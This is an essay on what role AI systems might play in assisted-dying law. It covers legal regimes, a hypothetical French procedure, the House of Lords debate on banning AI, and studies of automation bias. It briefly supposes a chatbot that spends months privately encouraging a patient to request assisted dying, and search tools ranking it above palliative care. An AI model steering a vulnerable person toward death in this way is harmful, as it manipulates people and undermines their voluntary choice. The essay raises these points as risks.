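# What part, if any, AI systems should take in assisted dying

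## How assisted-dying laws work and where AI could enter

Assisted dying is an umbrella term for two practices that some countries permit. In euthanasia, a clinician ends a person's life at that person's request. In assisted suicide, the person performs the final act with means that someone else has supplied. Many opponents dislike the umbrella term and use "assisted suicide" for both practices. Official names don't reliably distinguish the two. Canada's "medical assistance in dying" covers both, some American states use nearly the same words for assisted suicide alone, and Australian states use the term "voluntary assisted dying".

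AI systems now answer medical questions from the public, forecast the course of illnesses and read case files, so a country that permits assisted dying has to decide how much of this work, if any, they may do in assisted dying. AI could enter at four points. A person considering an assisted death could get advice from a chatbot. Software could help assess whether that person is eligible, or make the assessment alone. A machine could carry out part of the act. After the death, software could help check whether everyone followed the law. Someone might accept AI at one of these points and reject it at another, depending largely on what the law requires at each.

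Nearly all of these laws require that the person has capacity and that the request is voluntary. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. A request is voluntary if it is the person's own and does not result from pressure by others. A person can meet one condition without the other. A lucid woman who asks to die because her son keeps mentioning the cost of her care has capacity, but her request may not be voluntary. A man with advancing dementia may be under no pressure and still be unable to remember the facts long enough to weigh them.

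Assisted dying also differs from refusing or stopping treatment. In many countries where assisted dying is a crime, as elsewhere, an adult with capacity may generally decline a ventilator or another round of chemotherapy even if death will follow. The usual explanation is that the illness then causes the death, and that doctors may not treat a competent adult by force. The distinction is less clear in practice. Canada has a faster route for people whose natural death is "reasonably foreseeable". Under guidance from the country's association of assessors and providers, a patient may meet this test by declaring a serious intent to refuse treatment, such as antibiotics for a grave infection. Vachon and Beauregard (2026), in *An International Comparison of Assisted Dying Regimes*, point out that refusing treatment can then spare the patient the longer assessment. They write for Cardus, a Canadian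 think tank that wants tighter limits, but the guidance they quote supports their reading.

### Three kinds of law

Oregon's law, in use since 1997, is the model for the most restrictive assisted-dying laws. The person must be an adult with a terminal illness that will probably cause death within six months, and must take the lethal substance without help. Someone who is suffering unbearably but not dying does not qualify. The Australian states built on the same idea. Victoria's original law set the limit at six months, or twelve for neurodegenerative diseases such as motor neurone disease, according to *International Examples*, a guide by My Death, My Decision, a British group that campaigns for legalisation. The Australian Capital Territory is the exception, because its law, in effect since November 2025, requires a condition that will cause death but sets no time limit.

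A time limit appeals to people because it confines assisted dying to patients who are already dying. It also makes eligibility depend on a doctor's forecast, and doctors are often unsure of their forecasts. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of the British parliament, told colleagues in September 2026 that when predicting whether a patient will die within six months, "I am as often wrong as I am right", according to The Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

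The Netherlands and Belgium have no such limit for adults. They require unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, caused by an illness that may be terminal, chronic or psychiatric. Both the patient and a doctor must find the suffering unbearable and agree that no reasonable alternative remains. In the Netherlands, these tests are among the due care criteria, the statutory conditions a doctor must meet for euthanasia to be lawful. Both countries also allow euthanasia for some minors, under extra conditions.

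Canada belongs in this group but leaves more to the patient. Its 2016 law required a reasonably foreseeable natural death, a phrase that parliament never defined and that some clinicians have interpreted to include deaths ten years away. After a Quebec court ruling, parliament added a second track in 2021 for people whose death is not reasonably foreseeable, with an assessment period of at least ninety days. On either track, the patient alone decides whether the suffering is intolerable, and must consider the alternatives but need not try them. If a man with chronic pain turned down a treatment that would probably work, a Dutch doctor would have to refuse him euthanasia, but a Canadian assessor might find him eligible.

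Switzerland has no assisted-dying statute and relies instead on two articles of its penal code. One makes it a crime to kill a person at that person's request, and the other makes it a crime to help with a suicide from selfish motives. Helping for unselfish reasons is therefore legal, as long as the person who wants to die performs the final act. Other rules come from court rulings and from the non-profit organisations that provide the help. Dignitas, the best known of them, requires medical records, two consultations with the prescribing doctor and a long interview about capacity and pressure. Swiss law does not restrict assisted suicide to residents, so people travel there from countries with stricter laws.

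### The law in December 2026

Some form of assisted dying is lawful in the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Switzerland, Spain, Austria, Canada, Colombia, New Zealand, all six Australian states and a growing number of US states. Uruguay recently legalized it too. In Germany and Italy, constitutional courts allowed it, though the Italian ruling covers only people kept alive by life-support treatment.

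France made the largest change of 2026. After the Senate had rejected the assisted-dying bill three times, the National Assembly passed it alone on 15 July, by 291 votes to 241 with 29 abstentions (Xinhua, *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi*, 2026). The Constitutional Council upheld it on 14 August with three reservations, according to a notice from the legal office of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP, *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026*, 2026). The law appeared in the official journal five days later (RTL, *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français*, 2026). Nobody can use it yet, because it depends on decrees about the procedure, the supervising commission and a new information system (AP-HP, *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026*, 2026). A decree on the procedure was still a draft on 2 December (Robillard, *Un projet de décret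 détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, 2026). The health minister, Stéphanie Rist, has promised the decrees for January 2027, with the law to apply from that month (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Aide à mourir*).

Two islands in the British Isles also legislated. Jersey's law received Royal Assent in July, and Bailey (2026), in *Jersey’s assisted dying law granted Royal Assent ahead of planned 2027 launch*, expected the island to be the first place in the British Isles with a service. The law covers people expected to die within six months, or twelve if they have a neurodegenerative disease (The Irish Times, *Assisted dying close to becoming law in Jersey*, 2026). The Isle of Man followed on 20 October with a law for terminally ill residents who have capacity, as the campaign group Dignity in Dying reported in *Assisted dying legalised in Isle of Man* (2026).

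In Canada, people whose only condition is a mental illness were to become eligible on 17 March 2027, after two postponements. On 7 October, *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID* (Van Dyk, 2026) reported that the federal government would instead exclude them indefinitely. The justice minister tabled a bill to do this on 27 October (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). The bill would also allow advance directives, which are requests that people make before they lose capacity (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID*). Alberta has gone further, passing a law that will abolish the second track in that province and require a prognosis of twelve months or less once it takes effect.

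In England and Wales, the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults with less than six months to live request an assisted death. Two doctors and a panel of experts would have had to approve each request. The elected House of Commons passed the bill by 23 votes in June 2025. It failed in the unelected House of Lords because the time set aside for it ran out on 24 April 2026, before members had finished the committee stage, where they go over a bill clause by clause.

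People disagree about why the bill ran out of time. Lord Falconer, who led for the bill in the Lords, blamed "procedural wrangling" in the debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), and pointed to more than 100 hours of earlier debate in the Commons. Baroness Campbell of Surbiton denied that members had filibustered, and said they had spent fourteen days in committee on well-founded fears about subtle pressure, wrong prognoses and unequal care. Another critic cited two Lords committees that had faulted the bill for leaving too much to later regulations. The Associated Press sided with Falconer and wrote that the Lords had in effect filibustered the bill. Both accounts can be true, since people with sincere objections can also use up the available time. AI also came up in the Lords, in an exchange that belongs with the case for keeping it out.

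Lauren Edwards, a Labour member of the Commons, introduced an almost identical bill on 17 June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). If the Commons had passed it again, the Parliament Act would have stopped the Lords from blocking it a second time. The Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270, so helping someone to die remains a crime in England and Wales. The government took no side, and members voted by conscience. Opponents raised concerns about coercion and weak protection for disabled people, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists had warned of unanswered questions about people with mental illness.

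### One request, from first question to final report

The new French law sets out every step in unusual detail, so it is a good one to follow. The example here is a hypothetical woman of seventy with advanced motor neurone disease, living at home in Lyon in mid-2027, with the decrees assumed to be in force. The steps below come from the text that the deputies passed, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026). It lists duties but seldom gives reasons for them, so the harm each duty guards against mostly has to be inferred, though this is rarely difficult.

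A patient considering assisted dying will probably first ask about it outside any official process. She may ask her daughter, a nurse, or a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as the one behind a public chatbot, that its developer did not build for one medical task. No safeguard applies at this stage. Advice is the first stage where AI could enter, and it would be the hardest for a legislature to restrict, because she can have the conversation at any hour and need never mention it to a doctor.

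The legal procedure starts when she makes her request to a practising doctor. The doctor may not be her relative, partner or heir, which keeps people who might gain from her death away from the decision. She may not make or confirm the request by video consultation. If she cannot travel, the doctor must come to her, and a separate clause bars telemedicine companies from the procedure. A doctor who visits her at home can notice who else is there and whether she glances at them before answering.

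The doctor must then explain her condition, its likely course and the treatments available, offer a referral to a psychologist or psychiatrist, and tell her that she can withdraw at any time. If she wants palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering, the doctor must make sure that she can get it. These steps are meant to keep her from choosing death only because she doesn't know of something better or cannot get it. The draft decree is stricter. Robillard reported that it ends the procedure if she wants palliative care and none is available. A patient in a district without a palliative team could therefore end up with neither option because she said she wanted palliative care. Software could do some of this explaining, but that leaves open whether it would inform her or steer her, and whether it may bring up assisted dying at all, which some laws restrict even for clinicians.

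She puts the request in writing only at this point, or in some other form if she can no longer write. A written request distinguishes a settled wish from a remark made on a bad night, and it leaves evidence. Oregon requires three requests, spoken and written. In Canada, an independent witness must sign it.

To be eligible, she must be an adult and either a French citizen or a settled resident. Her illness must be incurable, life-threatening, and in an advanced or terminal phase, though the law sets no number of months. It must cause her suffering that treatment does not relieve, or that she finds unbearable after refusing or stopping treatment. Psychological suffering alone does not qualify her. She must also be able to express a free and informed choice.

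The first doctor may not assess the patient's medical eligibility or state of mind alone. A second doctor must take part, one who specializes in her disease, does not treat her, and neither supervises nor reports to the first. So must a nurse or other care worker, if possible one who already looks after her. They meet in person unless that is impossible. The first doctor then decides and gives the patient written reasons within fifteen days of her request. The second doctor is there to catch a wrong diagnosis, a missed depression, or a colleague who has grown too close to the patient or too keen on assisted dying. The check is limited because the specialist does not have to examine her and the first doctor alone makes the final decision. Spain requires a regional commission to approve each case in advance. In France hardly anyone but the patient can challenge the decision in court, so a son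 who believes his mother has lost capacity cannot do so unless he is her legal guardian.

AI could enter here as decision support, giving information or a recommendation to the doctor who decides, or as a replacement that makes the decision itself. The French text does not mention AI, but it assigns the decision to a doctor, which rules out a replacement. It does not stop that doctor from consulting a prognostic tool before the panel meets.

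An AI tool would have to assess different things under different laws. In Oregon, the hard medical question is how long the patient will live, which statistical software can forecast. In the Netherlands, it is whether the patient's suffering is unbearable and whether a reasonable alternative remains, which no laboratory test can settle. On Canada's second track, the patient makes the final judgment about her own suffering, so the assessment depends much more on whether she has capacity and is choosing voluntarily. An AI system that predicted survival perfectly would remove a large source of error in Oregon but do little to help a Dutch doctor assess a psychiatric patient.

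If the answer is yes, she must wait at least two days before she confirms. If more than three months pass, the doctor must reassess whether her choice is free and informed. Waiting periods guard against impulse and passing despair, and their length varies widely: ten days in Victoria's original law, fifteen in Oregon's, and twelve weeks in Austria, or two weeks for people in the terminal phase. On Canada's first track, assessment and death can happen on the same day. Some of the people these laws are meant for will die or lose capacity before a long wait ends.

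On the day, a doctor or nurse must check that the patient still wants to go ahead and that nobody is pressuring her to proceed or to stop. The procedure is suspended if there are signs of pressure to proceed, and if the doctor stops it for that reason, the public prosecutor must be told. After the check, the professional must stay in the room in case of difficulty. Most patients in Oregon have no such check, as Vachon and Beauregard note that the majority of those who took the substance in 2024 did so without the prescribing doctor or any other health worker present. In American states with laws like Oregon's, typically about a third of people who obtain a prescription never use it, some because they change their minds.

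French law requires the patient to administer the substance herself if she physically can, and otherwise allows a doctor or nurse to do it. In Canada, clinicians performed the final act in every case reported for 2024, whereas in Victoria, where the law made self-administration the default, patients did so in about 82% of cases between 2019 and 2024. A machine could also be used at this point. If our patient could no longer move her hands, a device that responded only to her command would let her perform the act herself. A system that judged whether it was time to administer the substance, by contrast, would take over the nurse's work, including watching for hesitation and pressure.

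The professionals involved must record each step in a national information system as it happens. A commission that includes doctors, senior judges and patients' representatives then checks every case against the law. It can refer a doctor to a disciplinary body or report a suspected crime to the prosecutor. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg have similar review committees, while Canada has no national one. These reviews are meant to expose unlawful deaths that would otherwise pass as ordinary ones, and to stop careless habits from spreading.

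The French records will be digital from the start, so software would fit most easily here. It could flag a confirmation that came one day after the decision instead of two, or a panel without a specialist. It would be unlikely to discover that the patient's son was in the next room unless somebody had written that down. Its mistakes would do a different sort of harm from mistakes at the bedside because the patient in the file is already dead, but a fault it missed could still lead to the next patient's death.

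## The case for keeping AI out

The simplest position is that AI should have no part in assisted dying. On 30 January 2026 Baroness Coffey, a former Conservative minister, asked the House of Lords to write that position into the English bill. Her Amendment 66 would have stopped anyone from using AI "to carry out any functions in any section or schedule of this Act". It made no exceptions and did not define AI. In an amendment list from October 2025, the ban and a duty to meet the patient face to face were a single amendment. By January they were separate, but the Lords still debated them one after the other, and many of the arguments about video calls came up again in the debate about AI.

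Coffey called her amendment "blunt" and said she wanted at least to have the debate, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026). She feared "a world of chatbots that removes the human element". She also complained about accuracy, because ChatGPT had once listed her as a director of Britain's financial regulator, a post she had never held. Developers can reduce such mistakes, so they are a poor reason for a permanent ban. The better arguments for keeping AI out would apply even to very accurate software.

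### Two groups who want the same ban

Some people want AI kept out because they oppose assisted dying itself. Baroness O'Loan, who co-signed the amendment, said that the health service exists to help people get better or stay as well as they can, and that assisted suicide has no place in it. If she is right, more accurate assessments would not make assisted dying acceptable, and AI would only make it quicker and more ordinary. Opponents can also argue that doctors' reluctance limits how routine the practice can become. A doctor who finds the work troubling may do it slowly or refuse to do it, whereas software would never refuse on grounds of conscience.

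Even so, a ban might not serve the opponents' own aims. Software that noticed a coerced request after two doctors had missed it would prevent a death that opponents would also want to prevent. An opponent who would ban it anyway has to believe that it would make assisted dying look safe, and that this would lead to more deaths than the software prevented. That prediction may be true, but nobody in the debate offered evidence for it.

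Others accept assisted dying but want people to do the work. Chris Jones, a South African theologian, comes close to this position in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone*. He argues that a competent person with a severe illness should be able to decide how and when to die, but he thinks fully autonomous machines would cross a moral boundary here, because dying calls for a presence and a recognition that machines cannot fully provide. He would still let AI forecast an illness or help manage symptoms, so he would not go as far as Amendment 66.

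Someone stricter than Jones could argue that people should carry out every step, because the early steps shape the later ones. Suppose a patient pauses for a long time before she says yes, and the software that summarises the conversation leaves out the pause. The doctor who reads the summary will judge her request without knowing about the pause.

If trials showed that a program recognised pressure on patients more reliably than doctors do, opponents of assisted dying would have no reason to change their minds about the practice. Those who accept assisted dying but want AI kept out of it would have to either reconsider the ban on AI or hold that a human encounter matters even when it makes the assessment no more accurate.

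### The argument from human encounter

Speakers in the Lords argued that an assessor learns more by meeting the patient in person. Earl Howe said that judgments about capacity and pressure depend on how a patient says something as well as on what she says. Lord Blencathra gave examples of what a camera can miss, such as a whispered instruction or a look that does not match the words. Both were speaking about video calls, but the point applies at least as well to a questionnaire scored by software.

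The evidence for this claim is weaker than its supporters suggested. O'Loan said that doctors suspect only 5% of cases of elder abuse, and argued that AI would be ill-equipped to pick up such subtle signs. If her figure is right, a doctor's presence is already a poor safeguard. Baroness Gerada, a doctor, said she had assessed thousands of patients remotely during the Covid pandemic "with no evidence of increased coercion or harm", but a doctor who misses coercion will usually have no evidence of it. Lord Markham thought that a chatbot might detect coercion if it talked to someone over a long period. If he was right, this claim would favour using AI, but nobody in the chamber could show whether he was.

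The other claim is about what we owe a person who asks to die. The Bishop of Hereford, Richard Jackson, told the Lords that such decisions require intelligence, wisdom and love, and he followed Thomas Aquinas in defining love as "to will the good of the other" (Church Times, *Lords debate use of AI to medically assess terminally ill patients*, 2026). The point doesn't depend on theology. A woman who says she wants to die may also be asking whether anyone would mind. A doctor can care whether she dies, can offer to come back on Thursday, and will have to live with having agreed. A program might classify her request correctly without giving her any of this.

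Many people seem to share some of this intuition. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and Francis, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people and found that they approved less of end-of-life decisions made by an AI doctor than of those made by a human doctor. The cases involved life support, so they bear only indirectly on assisted dying. Participants' doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the gap, and that part may shrink as the systems improve. Any gap that remained would be closer to what the bishop had in mind.

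The bishop's claim faces two good objections. The first is that a dying woman who made up her mind months ago may want an assessor who is quick rather than one who wills her good. The second is that a tired stranger with a form to fill in is unlikely to show her much love. The second is correct, since a law that requires a meeting cannot make it a good one. The first is less persuasive, because under all of these laws someone has to judge her request, however settled it is, and she can reasonably want a judge who will also die one day.

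Even if the argument succeeds, it only justifies requiring a person to be present, which is a narrower rule than Coffey's. A doctor at the bedside could still have used software to read the scan. France's new law already requires a person to be present, without mentioning AI.

### Hidden pressure, learned answers and too few doctors

Baroness Berridge pointed out that the bill did not deal with pressure from anything other than a human being, and said that AI can make coercion harder to see. A doctor may notice if a son who wants his mother's house answers for her, but if a chatbot has spent months privately encouraging her to ask for assisted dying, the doctor will see only a calm woman with a clear request. O'Loan added that a chatbot or search engine could rank assisted dying above palliative care. This is a serious worry because there is evidence that AI can change people's minds.

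Amendment 66 would have done little about it, however, because a patient who talks to a chatbot at home is not carrying out a function under the Act. The ban would have applied if a doctor had sent her to a chatbot for the preliminary discussion, a possibility that O'Loan also raised. In other cases, Lord Falconer, the bill's sponsor, relied on the conversations with doctors that the bill required. Those conversations could help, but only if the doctor thought to ask which AI systems the patient had been using and what answers she had received.

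Baroness Finlay also warned about faked recordings. The bill let the approval panel accept a recorded statement when there were medical reasons for using one, and criminals can now fake a voice convincingly. A ban on official uses of AI would not deter someone already prepared to forge a dying person's request, but requiring a live meeting would make the forgery much harder.

Berridge next argued that people could learn the right answers. Someone who would fail a face-to-face assessment might watch videos about a system's questions, practise, and qualify. She gave no example, but the worry is plausible wherever a program asks everyone the same questions and scores them the same way. A relative could just as easily coach a reluctant patient. But this is more an objection to predictable tests than to AI, because doctors who work through a fixed checklist have the same weakness, and a good interviewer,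 human or artificial, can vary the questions.

Berridge worried most about staffing. She expected few doctors to take part, and cited a letter in which all of Plymouth's senior palliative medicine doctors had warned that the bill would make their services worse. If doctors like these stayed away, she said, parts of the country might be tempted to fill the gap with AI. The letter does not show that they would stay away, but a health service that has promised patients an assessment and cannot find the assessors will look for ways to use less of each doctor's time. Berridge also suspected that a small pool of doctors would affect any AI tool that learned from their cases. It might, because the tool could repeat a few enthusiasts' habits across the country.

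Supporters of assisted dying worry that such a shortage leaves patients to die waiting for something the law allows them. Opponents take it as a sign that the profession does not want to do this, and think a machine should not be used to bypass its refusal.

### The argument from gradual adoption

Lord Wolfson, a Conservative, said he spoke in an exploratory spirit, but he gave the best reason to legislate early. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, he said the use of AI is "often incremental and not the result of a conscious policy ...".

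Software could end up assessing whether patients have the capacity to choose an assisted death without anyone at the clinic or in Parliament having chosen to let it. Suppose a clinic buys software that transcribes consultations, and an update adds summaries. A year later, the software arranges the summaries under the headings of the official form and drafts a sentence under "capacity". A doctor with four more patients to see reads it and signs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the signature more likely. The doctor has made the decision in law, but the software has in practice assessed the patient's capacity.

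Slippery-slope arguments often fail because people can stop at any step. This one is stronger than most because none of its steps looks like a decision about who may die, so people might not stop. O'Loan, for example, had signed an amendment banning every use of AI, yet she said in her speech that people would "obviously" use it to record meetings. She was probably right to allow that, because a full record may be the only evidence left once the patient is dead, but recording was also the first step in the imaginary clinic.

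On this argument, someone has to set a limit in advance, at a point that doctors and software companies can recognise when they reach it. The clinic could still have had good reason to buy the transcription software.

### Replies to the amendment

In the Parallel Parliament transcript, Gerada told the Lords in reply that AI was already used in the telephone system, computerised records, consultation notes and prescription checks. Under the amendment, she said, a patient could not even ring the surgery, and would have to come in or send a relative. This is a rather strict reading, since a phone system that routes a call is arguably not carrying out a function under the Act. But the amendment left "carry out" undefined, and doctors could have been imprisoned for breaking the bill's rules, so few would have wanted to test the point in court.

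Baroness Merron, the health minister, addressed only whether the amendment would work, and thought it could make the bill undeliverable. As the health service builds AI into all its systems, she said, it may become "difficult or even impossible" to separate the ones doctors use for assisted dying. The result could be a parallel service that is "left behind" and less safe for patients. Anyone who accepts assisted dying should take this seriously, because a patient who asks to die needs a correct diagnosis as much as anyone else. But Merron's reply also supports Wolfson, because if nobody can separate these systems later, Parliament has a reason to decide now what they may do.

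Lord Stevens agreed that the amendment was too broad and warned against treating human judgment as the gold standard. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, he cited a study of 98,000 people in London. Clinicians were right 74% of the time about whether a patient would live for two weeks, and 83% of the time about whether a patient would live for more than a year, but only 32% of the time about whether a patient had weeks or months left. The bill's six-month limit depended on forecasts in that middle range, so a ban on prognostic software would have kept it out of the part of the assessment that doctors do worst.

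The bishop suggested narrowing the ban. He wanted to keep the tools that read scans and X-rays, and to exclude from the decision a general-purpose or superintelligent AI that was "still to be developed". His distinction between tools and decision-makers is useful, but it should depend on the job a system does rather than the kind of system it is. A simple program that adds up a questionnaire and prints "eligible" is making the decision if everyone follows its output, while a doctor who uses a far more capable model to translate a leaflet is using it only as a tool.

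### A narrower ban

Markham summed up the mood of the debate: AI could be an input, but a human being had to make the final decision. Falconer agreed, and thought the bill already ensured this, since a court could imprison a doctor but not a machine. Coffey withdrew the amendment and said she might return to the subject at the report stage, which the bill never reached. Nobody therefore had to write a better version. One that answered the objections might read:

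> No one may use artificial intelligence to hold a conversation that this Act requires, or to decide, score or recommend whether a person has capacity, is free from pressure or should receive assistance. The doctors and panel members must make those judgments themselves after meeting that person.

This wording would still allow the telephones, records and prescriptions Gerada mentioned, and would let doctors use software for diagnosis and prognosis. It would also largely meet Merron's objection, although clinics would have to switch off any feature that drafted an opinion on capacity. O'Loan had asked about a device that responds to the blink of an eye. The wording would let a patient use such a device to carry out her own command, while barring anyone from using it to judge whether she still had capacity.

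The words "score or recommend" matter most because they stop software from assessing the patient's mind or advising on whether she should die. Without them, the sentence would add little to what Falconer believed the bill already achieved, and the clinic with the helpful summaries could carry on as before.

The narrower ban still has drawbacks. It would rule out Markham's coercion detector, even if the detector worked. Parliament could exempt software that only raises an alarm, on the ground that a false alarm leads to another conversation while a false clearance may lead to a death. But doctors who got used to the software might start to treat no alarm as a clearance. The ban would also be hard to enforce against a doctor who pasted notes into a chatbot at home. And it would not deal with O'Loan's concern that a prognostic tool trained on biased data could wrongly label some groups of patients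 as terminal.

Someone who accepts assisted dying but wants people rather than AI systems to judge each request could reasonably settle for this sentence. An opponent of assisted dying could also vote to include it and still vote against the bill as a whole.

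## The case for AI that helps while people decide

Such a narrow ban would leave many tasks for software. That suggests a middle position in which AI may prepare and check a case and inform the people involved, while a named person makes every decision the law requires.

Hannah van Kolfschooten takes roughly this position in *The 'Sarco Suicide Pod' and Beyond*, an essay prompted by a new device for assisted suicide. She sees possible uses for AI before, during and after an assisted death, but wants it to remain "a tool in human hands". *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues similarly that, in disputes over continuing life support, software should help patients, doctors and ethics committees deliberate, while doctors or courts keep the final responsibility. The paper also concedes that doctors may be tempted to let the software decide, and most of the case for the middle position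 depends on how often they would.

### Why supporters want the help

Dutch euthanasia cases keep increasing, and the country's review committees have shown interest in technology that might ease their work, according to an abstract published by the Law Centre for Health and Law at the University of Amsterdam. Elsewhere, too few doctors are willing to take part. In the Australian state of Victoria, ten doctors coordinated or consulted on 55% of all cases in 2023/24, according to Clinical Services Journal's *UK governments must learn from other countries to prepare for assisted dying*. About half of Australian requests never end in an assisted death, but staff have to process those too. When so few doctors handle so many cases, others can't easily make up for the time they spend on forms.

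*Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* reports that doctors in New Zealand complained about the forms. One doctor, called Evan in the study, said that patients get "dragged through dozens of pages of repetitive questions". People who provide assisted dying are not neutral judges of its safeguards, and some of the repetition has a purpose. Asking a patient the same question two weeks apart shows whether her answer is stable. Software could handle repetition that serves no such purpose, such as copying her diagnosis onto a fourth form.

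Supporters also hope AI would make assessments more consistent. Some inconsistency arises because doctors forget a step or don't know about a treatment, and a program that gives every doctor the same reminders could reduce it. But some arises because the law can be read in different ways. If two Canadian assessors disagree about what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable" death, software could make them agree only by imposing an interpretation that parliament should choose.

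The patient also might not get the time saved. A clinic could use it to see more patients, and some tools save no time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. Live AI suggestions made the consultations about 11% longer.

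### Six tasks, and how their errors would show

Software is safer to use for tasks where somebody would notice its mistakes. This is fairly true of checking dates and signatures. In the French procedure, a program could warn the doctor that a waiting period was still running, or that the panel's specialist was already treating the patient. The doctor would still look at the file and decide whether to go on. That check would quickly expose a false alarm, but a fault the program missed might not be noticed until after the death. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of automated systems, in aviation for example, overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A screen that shows every step with its date is therefore better than a green tick, which gives the doctor nothing to check.

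Drafting reports is similar, as long as the report only records facts. Software can fill in the dates, the diagnosis and the names of those present, and the doctor who was there can correct them. But if software also drafts the reasons and the doctor signs them without checking, as in the imaginary clinic, a reviewer will see a careful assessment that never took place. The doctor should write the reasons, even if they come out shorter and clumsier.

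Summarising records is riskier. Someone who has been ill for six years may have a thousand pages of letters and test results, and a doctor with a free half hour will not read them all. A program could reduce them to three pages with links to the originals, and the doctor would open the original of anything that eligibility depends on. That would expose a wrong diagnosis but not the omission of, for example, a nurse's note that the patient seemed afraid of her son, because nothing in the summary would prompt the doctor to look for it. A second doctor could catch the omission by reading the full record, but that would use up much of the time saved.

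There is also very little evidence on such summaries. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* (Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues, 2026) found only fifteen studies of AI in use in palliative care. In one, a language model turned insurance data into written summaries; the study involved three care team members and three patients.

When no interpreter is available, a relative often translates, and that relative may be the person putting pressure on the patient, perhaps to inherit a house. Translation software removes that conflict of interest, but neither the doctor nor the patient can hear its mistakes. It might translate "I can't go on like this" as "I don't want to go on", and the conversation would continue from that misunderstanding. Software is good enough for appointments and leaflets, but a professional interpreter should be present for the request and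 its confirmation, or should at least check a recording before the doctor decides.

A patient who can no longer speak can use a device that follows her eyes as she picks letters on a screen and then reads out her words. This leaves the decision with her. The risk comes from predictive text, because if she selects "I want to" and the program offers endings, she may be exhausted enough to accept one that is only nearly right. The doctor can turn prediction off for this conversation, and can also ask the same question in two opposite forms, so that answering yes to both or no to both would reveal an error. Peerawong and colleagues also describe software that looks for pain in the faces of people with dementia. It could prompt a nurse to check a patient's pain relief, but its interpretation of her face does not count as a request from her.

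The sixth task is listing treatments that the patient has not tried. The program would compare her record with clinical guidelines, the doctor and a specialist would judge which options were reasonable, and she would decide whether she wanted any of them. A specialist would quickly remove a treatment the patient had already had, but a missing treatment is harder to notice, and a short list may look like proof that no options remain. A long list could also do harm if a dying woman has to discuss and decline many unlikely treatments before anyone will consider her request. The evidence is limited. Peerawong and colleagues found only one study of treatment suggestions, in which five experts assessed ChatGPT's advice on ten written cases.

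In nearly all of these tasks, people will probably notice what the software wrongly adds but miss what it leaves out. Keeping the decision with a doctor therefore protects the patient only if the doctor sometimes checks information beyond the software's output.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the best reason to doubt that people would catch an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions in a row to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so hospitals should not expect the same figures. But later trials with other designs suggest a similar effect.

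In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed twenty hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the other half could consult advice with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect the doctors from the errors. Because the researchers planted those errors, the result is better evidence about doctors than about that model,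 which newer ones have long since overtaken.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 American clinicians on real cases of patients who could not breathe properly. On decisions where the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its prediction chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone.

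Other studies are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only 12 times, while 477 readings went from wrong to right with its help. A chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist also seems to have done little harm of this kind. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's reports with those of doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is useful evidence from real clinics, but the comparison could have missed a few serious errors that doctors had copied.

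So accurate software probably does more good than harm in diagnosis. The safeguard has a limit, though, because the pathologists in the lung study were usually wrong where the AI was wrong, and people cannot correct mistakes they share with the software. Assisted dying adds a further difficulty, because all of these researchers could compare the doctors' answers with a known diagnosis, but there is no known answer to whether a request is voluntary.

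### What made doctors harder to mislead

In two experiments, explaining an AI's advice did little to protect clinicians when the advice was wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists twenty cases each. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they still gave the model's diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time, so an AI that lists untried treatments should probably not rank them. An older experiment with 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system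 harm*, also found that image-based explanations gave no significant protection against biased advice.

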